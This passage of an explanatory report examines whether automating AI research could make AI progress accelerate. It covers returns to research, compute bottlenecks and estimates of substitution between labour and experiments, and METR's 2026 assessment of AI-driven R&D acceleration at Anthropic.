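They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates once AI has fully automated AI research. Most of the adjustments are judgment calls, and each is large compared with the gap between the final figure and the threshold. Without the factor of 1.45, for instance, the same steps would end at about 0.7.

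A return above 1 today may not last. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling, the best that any software could do with a given amount of compute. To estimate the ceiling, they first compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train, its training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They then guess how far AI could surpass human learning through better data, better learning algorithms and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold gains, or about 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

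The ceiling is the most speculative part of the model. In comments on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors agreed that a much wider range would be fair and would give more weight to very dramatic outcomes.

Their simulations begin when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster at once, with a median of 8. With no growth in compute, the results are:

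| Progress at recent rates | Probability that it takes a year or less | Probability that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

At the median values, nearly all of the extra speed comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden's return of 1.2 corresponds to a feedback exponent of only 1.05, because they assume a lot of duplicated effort and give experiments half the weight in research. In their formula, progress then gets only about 15% faster before the falling return starts to slow it, so the acceleration adds hardly anything to a lead.

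The initial jump can matter much more. If a follower deploys the same agents three months after the leader, and the leader's research runs eight times as fast in the meantime, the leader makes two years of software progress at the old pace before the follower's jump begins, whether the return to research is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the jump would be less sudden if weaker agents had already found the easy improvements, but their broad conclusions did not change when they simulated a gradual build-up.

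Progress can also be fast while it is slowing. In an example from Forethought, the return to research is 0.7 and the first doubling of AI software takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a bit less than a year. Diminishing returns will eventually shrink the lead of a developer that started first, but its rivals may face a large gap before then.

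### The threshold when agents do part of the work

Putting *CA* in place of *L* assumes that agents do all the research, so that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the research workforce. The gain is smaller as long as people, experiments and other inputs contribute to the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace what happens when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

1. The same training compute now produces a more capable model. Call the rise in capability *c*%.
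2. A more capable model adds to the overall research effort. If each 1% of capability adds *e*%, effort rises by *e* × *c*%.
3. Research effort has the exponent *λ* in the Jones equation, so the speed of improvement rises by *λ* × *e* × *c*%.
4. The higher level of efficiency also has a direct effect on the speed of improvement, which is a change of (1 − *β*)%.

Growth accelerates if the speed of improvement rises by more than the 1% that efficiency did, so that 1 − *β* + *λ* × *e* × *c* is greater than 1. Subtracting 1 − *β* from both sides and dividing by *β* gives a threshold with three parts:

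(*λ*/*β*) × *e* × *c* > 1

For growth to speed up, the return to research, multiplied by the gain in research effort per unit of capability and the gain in capability per unit of efficiency, must exceed 1. If agents do everything and efficiency translates fully into research effort, the product of the two gains, *e* × *c*, is 1 and only the return to research matters. But if the return is 1.25 and a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.7% to research effort, the full product is 0.875 and growth slows. A return above 1 may therefore not be enough while agents still depend on other inputs. The paper's rough calibration puts the full product below 1 at present.

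Diminishing returns in software research alone do not rule out explosive growth, because other feedback loops can make up the shortfall. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and derives a condition for explosive growth from the combined strength of these loops. For example, better software can help design better chips, and better chips can run more software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

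Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to a single company by treating output as its revenue. A better model earns more money, which buys chips and data for the next one. In their version, growth accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

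A company that settles for weaker agents could therefore have both slower research and less revenue to spend on it. The loss of revenue is less certain to hold back research, because outside investors fund much of AI companies' spending. A company with disappointing sales can still buy chips if investors believe in it. The economic loops are also slower than the software loop, because the money has to be turned into working hardware before it speeds up research.

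### Why an acceleration may be only a spurt

Agents are likely to improve some parts of AI development much more than others, and the neglected parts then limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that are both necessary for building a model and whose compute costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency *A* is given by:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

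Suppose both efficiencies start at 1, so that overall efficiency, *A*, is 0.5, and AI can improve only the second process. Doubling *A*₂ raises *A* to 0.67, a gain of a third. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises the total gain to 82%. Even if the second process eventually needs no resources, *A* only doubles, to 1, because the first process still needs as many resources as before.

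*A*₂ may improve explosively at first. A developer watching its own research could reasonably conclude that the feedback had passed the threshold, and it would be right for a while. But unless AI also starts to improve *A*₁, the feedback weakens as the second process becomes a smaller share of the cost.

A second cause of spurts is a low ceiling on some kinds of improvement. If the code that runs a model's calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boost where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a trained model run faster, and a smaller one where it takes many, as with new model designs.

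When progress comes in spurts, a developer can lose only so much by settling for good-enough agents. In the example with two processes, a developer that never adopts the better agents falls behind by at most a factor of two in efficiency, and one that adopts them late still gets the whole doubling and closes the gap. The loss can exceed a factor of two only if the better agents also speed up the part of the work that was holding everyone back.

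*An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, 2026) describes a related limit. Tadepalli explains that in this model AI labor is abundant, but AI can pick apples only up to a certain height, which represents the research tasks within its reach. Adding more pickers of the same height would clear the low branches sooner but would not bring the higher apples within reach. If AI research works like this, last year's agents will take a developer almost as far as this year's until the easier tasks are done, and the choice of agent will suddenly start to matter at that point.

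### More agents or smarter agents

In the Jones equation, unlike the apple-picking model, efficiency and capability are interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a mediocre agent could replace a brilliant one.

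Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks, all necessary to some degree. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on them. Gains in efficiency eventually add little if people still have to do the remaining tasks. More capable agents can do more of the tasks, but unless efficiency also improves, a fixed stock of chips has less compute for each one. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

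In the model, a developer that never gives its agents new kinds of tasks can still gain from cheaper agents, but only up to a limit. If *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, unlimited agents can raise research output to at most 1/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)) times what the human staff could do alone. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If *α* is 80% and no substitution is possible, the limit is a factor of 5, as in Amdahl's law. With *σ* at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 62. A developer that settles at 80% could therefore keep speeding up its research for a long time by running more agents, or run out of gains quite soon, depending on *σ*, which is hard to measure.

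To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. To estimate how fast efficiency grows, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen.

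| | Central estimate of the return | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Its clearest result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

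Those who expect a stronger acceleration can reply that smarter agents may reach ideas that adding more agents would not. Every estimate of *β* comes from research by people whose abilities changed little while they worked. Ideas that got harder for them to find may be easy for an agent that sees connections no human would. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about putting *CA* into the Jones equation, which then describes an explosion of labor because the agents become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because at every stage AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

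Tadepalli's model does not settle the question, because it treats an agent that surpasses the best human at choosing research directions as merely a more efficient agent. This leaves out the possibility that superhuman judgment drives the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden account for greater capability by doubling their estimate of the return, which still puts it only slightly above 1. But they base the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, neither of which can show what an agent smarter than any human researcher would find.

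## Does a shortage of chips for experiments limit what better research agents can add?

Even an agent smarter than any human researcher would have to test most of its ideas. Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a new model design or training method will work, so developers train models with and without it and compare the results. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests. It doesn't include the computing power used for a released model's final training run or for running the research agents. If agents already propose more tests than a developer's chips can run, better agents may add little, so the developer may lose little by settling for last year's agents.

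### How much compute goes into experiments

Developers spend far more compute on finding out what works than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% paid for synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models as well as experiments at various scales, so the share spent strictly on experiments was below 90%.

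To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu used documents that two Chinese developers published when they went public in January 2026:

| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These figures are rough. The OpenAI total comes from investor documents that reached the press and included a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers wait between runs, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

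The spending shows that developers find experiments worth buying. A shortage of experiments would hold back better agents less if extra research labour could make up for the missing ones.

### How well research labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. The previous section applied it to different research tasks. Here it compares research labour, *L*, from people and agents together, with experiment compute, *E*. If both have equal weight, the standard formula for research output is:

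*F* = (½*E*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *E* × *L*. Suppose *E* stays at 1 and research labour starts at 1, so output also starts at 1. One developer settles for agents that multiply its research labour by 10, while a rival uses agents that multiply it by 100.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Rival's advantage | Highest possible output |
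|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 9% | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 2.2 times | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 7 times | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/*E* + 1/*L*), so a satisficing developer with ten times the labour gets 2/1.1, or 1.82, times the output. This is Amdahl's law again, for a project that starts out spending half its time on experiments. A rival with ten times as much research labour as that developer gets only 9% more done. At σ = 2, agents can replace most experiments with careful thought, and the developer loses six sevenths of its potential output by settling.

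The rival's advantage also depends on the weights. If experiments have a weight of 20% instead of 50% and σ is still 0.5, the two outputs are 3.6 and 4.8, and the advantage grows from 9% to 35%.

The example also holds experiment compute fixed, although developers can move chips between experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. More efficient agents need fewer chips for the same work, which leaves more for experiments. Suppose agents supply all the labour, and each developer starts with its research chips split equally between agents and experiments, then changes the split to maximise output. At σ = 0.5, agents ten times as efficient raise output to 2.3 and agents a hundred times as efficient raise it to 3.3, which gives the rival a 43% advantage.

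### What AI companies' spending suggests about σ

The first empirical estimate of σ for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They also show how it changes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration when agents can do all the research labour but the stock of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the return to research has to exceed 1, as in the previous section.
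- If σ is exactly 1, the return has to exceed 1 after multiplication by labour's weight. With a weight of one third, the estimated return of 1.89 for language models would shrink to 0.63.
- If σ is below 1, research effort cannot rise above a ceiling. Growth then keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

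Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost should use σ% more compute per employee. Their estimate of σ is therefore the slope of the line that relates compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices, with both on a logarithmic scale.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They used rental rates for AI chips as the price of compute. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of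 training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

In the baseline version, the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour can easily replace compute. The alternative version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models, so it replaces *E* with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

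The two versions give different results because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages while the largest models grew enormously. Companies used far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies did not replace such experiments with staff.

Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is right. The baseline has relatively better data, but if it had described research correctly, its estimate should not have changed when they added training compute. The alternative has a more basic weakness, because setting research compute at a third of training compute makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The data therefore cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly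 wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot over time.

The baseline estimate is also less stable than it first appears. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. The second figure is on the other side of the threshold, although the paper describes the results as qualitatively similar. In the alternative version, σ stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

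Others borrow figures from older industries. One estimate of the σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. With that value and equal weights, adding any number of agents could make research at most about five times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, which may be quite different from the effect of smarter ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

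Forethought considers values of σ between about 0.83 and 1 most likely, and concludes that a shortage of compute would have little effect early in an acceleration. But by the same formula, multiplying labour by 1,000 multiplies output by 10 at σ = 0.83 and by 32 at σ = 1, which is already a large difference. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, despite the bottleneck.

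### Whether small experiments are enough

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can use the same chips to train twice as many test models of a given capability and run twice as many agents. Research effort then doubles for any value of σ, and acceleration again depends on the return to research. But if test models have to grow with the largest models, better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they make the final runs more powerful along with the tests.

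Forethought argues that experiments near the frontier cannot be essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments. If algorithmic progress depended on them, it should have slowed down. However, this argument is based on the number of experiments possible worldwide, and the number a leading company could run may have fallen less.

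Small experiments can mislead when the benefit of an idea depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

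Most of the newer components the same researchers tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefit did not seem to grow with scale. Most of the progress they measured came from two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

A researcher who ran only one small test would have missed most of this progress. But the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, where the largest model had just 29 million parameters. Researchers can therefore detect some large-scale benefits with little compute by training models of several small sizes and following the trend. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI similarly predicted some of the model's properties from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute, as Forethought notes in its report on automating AI R&D.

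Such predictions can also fail. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated how developers should divide additional compute between larger models and more data. They recommended too little data, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in their experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this balance made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Agents that extrapolate more reliably than people would reduce the need for large experiments, but developers would still need some large runs to check the agents' predictions.

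Even a correct prediction may be of little use to a developer who lacks the compute for the final run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more training compute. They also suggest that researchers short of compute might discover methods better suited to small runs.

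Developers can also look for improvements that need fewer experiments. Forethought's examples include fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which take little compute compared with training a new model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds algorithmic progress that requires no experiments. These improvements might sustain an acceleration even if research on new model designs ran short of chips, but nobody knows how much progress they can bring.

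### Better-chosen experiments

Better agents can also get more out of each experiment. They might find bugs before a run starts, test the most promising idea first, or stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. In the worked example, halving the number of experiments an agent needs has the same effect as doubling *E*. If the rival's hundredfold agents can work with half as many experiments and the satisficing developer's tenfold agents cannot, the rival's output at σ = 0.5 rises from 1.98 to 3.9, which takes it from 9% above the satisficing developer's output to more than twice that output. A shortage of chips can therefore make the choice of agent more important, if the better agents also have better judgment.

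*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgment on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

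The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. On the seven tasks that neither model refused, the compute ratio was 2.25 for Opus 5.5 and 1.68 for Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model. If those estimates are accurate, a developer using Fable 5.1 would need about a third more compute to match one using Opus 5.5, but the intervals overlap so much that the real difference could be zero.

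The compute advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn added this trend to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the probability that better judgment about experiments could by itself produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. That increase assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that tasks with quick feedback on a single chip are representative of frontier research. The models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result with few experiments, but the best result they can reach is improving much more slowly. The best models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

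TasteVal kept the compute budget the same for everyone, so it doesn't measure σ. A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu planned to run trials of this kind. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the data they wanted from AI companies, and noted that it would be expensive. They suggested that companies could save money by running the trial with agents instead of people, or by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

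Results from a trial with small models might not hold for frontier models, and repeating the trial at full scale would take as much compute as a frontier training run. Bottlenecks are also hard to judge from inside a company. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic several times during an assessment in October 2026, according to a summary by Globaia.

### Who leads when chips are scarce

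If agents cannot replace experiments, the developer with the most chips has the advantage. Suppose the developer with the tenfold agents has twice as much experiment compute as its rival with the hundredfold agents. At σ = 0.5, where agents are a poor substitute for experiments, its output is 3.3 and the rival's is 1.98, so it can settle for worse agents and still do two thirds more research. At σ = 2, where agents substitute more easily, its output is 5.2 and the rival's is 30, so the extra chips do little to close the gap.

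Owning chips does not guarantee a research lead, since the owner may prefer to rent them out. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Both companies can use that capacity for their own experiments.

A lead in chips can also compound through revenue, by the economic loop described in the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the part of this loop that runs through training needs no improvement in algorithms. Even if its research agents contributed nothing, a company could sell access to its model, use the proceeds to train a larger one, and sell that too. Progress through this route would accelerate if each 1% gain in capability brought in enough revenue to buy the chips and data for a further gain of more than 1%. A developer with mediocre research agents could therefore extend its lead through strong sales.

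According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would grow by a third each year and take almost two and a half years to double. Some of this money comes from investors instead of customers, so the figures reflect more than the strength of the revenue loop.

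The supply of chips limits how long such growth can last. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company whose purchases grow faster than that takes a rising share of the total. Leading developers still have room to do this, since most AI compute probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI. But investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that a faster overall build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Without a faster build-out, a developer that has already outbid the other users of AI chips can increase its share further only by taking chips from rival developers.

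## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

AI companies have been the main source of details about their own technology and its risks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The most detailed outside check on the pace of their research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was the main reason. If so, better research agents speed up AI research, at least at one company. There is much less evidence on whether they also make the pace keep rising.

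### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in roughly as much time as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

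Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate is an overall judgment based on many kinds of evidence, most of it not public.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores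 alone don't rule out either hardly any acceleration or a near tripling.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The newer, unreleased models fit a lasting change in the trend better than a single jump.

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Other developers may instead tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a reason to trust the figure from Anthropic's models alone.

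METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

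In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's two estimates into a pace 1.7 times the historical one, counting only the speedup from AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding bears directly on the shortage of experiment compute, but readers cannot check it because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, and much of the evidence that progress had sped up. METR says the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how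 to interpret much of the full evidence.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and it implies that Anthropic believes its rivals could learn from how it uses AI in research.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

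Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to treat progress as dramatically accelerated once it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

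### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The share can be that high even if projects finish only a little sooner, because engineers may spend the time they save reviewing Claude's code.

The volume of code is slightly more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on a researcher's total output, which depends on more than code. The gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold under every standard economic model that Kwa tried. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in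 code is only a fourfold rise in work done.

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. The figure shows a rapid change in who leads the work, but the work Claude led may not have been what was limiting the pace of research.

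OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months, but that share may still be small. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.1% to 10% would fit OpenAI's statement, and so would one from 0.01% to 1%. The figure also measures only an input to research, so it doesn't show whether output increased. At most, it suggests that OpenAI's managers expect the agents' work to be worth the compute it uses.

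The remaining evidence comes from asking people how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, and about four times among Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic facts about the fourfold figure, such as what question the staff answered and how long they spent answering it.

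There are good reasons to doubt such self-reports. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about today's agents, but self-reports are still a problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, as well as METR's own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

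By October, Anthropic staff reported in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, someone who prepares an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the training run.

### How far the feedback is from the threshold

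In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation and found the feedback too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. For acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three factors has to exceed 1, and they set the first, the return to research, at 1. To link efficiency to capability, they use the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Tripling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about seven points.

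With those two values, research effort has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for every additional ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To see how large the gain has been, they look back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the first version of Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI added nothing to productivity at the beginning and multiplied it by four at the end, the average gain per point is:

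4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%

Reaching 15% per point over the same 16 points would have required a much larger total gain:

1.15^16 ≈ 9.4

On this calculation, AI would have had to make Anthropic's researchers more than nine times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, but its staff reported being four times as productive.

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, and say they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to better models. The staff were also describing only their own work, but research effort includes experiments too. If labour and experiments have equal weight and can partly replace each other (σ = 1), a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, or adds about 4% per point. Finally, the survey asked about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8.

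An average can also hide a strong trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research a good deal, while the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had no noticeable effect on it. If most of the fourfold gain came with the last few points, the feedback may have been far above 9% by the end.

The return to research is nearly as uncertain. With the fastest efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% would exceed it. With the slowest, the threshold is about 42%. The calculation puts the feedback below the threshold at the central values, but changing one poorly measured number can reverse that result.

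METR's later finding is of limited use for the calibration because METR measured how fast capability was rising, not how much each rise adds to research. The October polls offer more support, since a gain of 12 is above 9.4. But the best internal model in October was presumably well past Opus 4.8, and a twelvefold gain averages 15% per point only if it took fewer than 18 points.

### Working back from the pace to the researchers

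In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster the researchers must have become for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Model capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any acceleration must come from better methods. Supposing compute and methods each used to contribute half of progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra's own assumptions give a speedup in methods of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimates are uncertain.

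New methods require both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase, and notes that this is close to the figure of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

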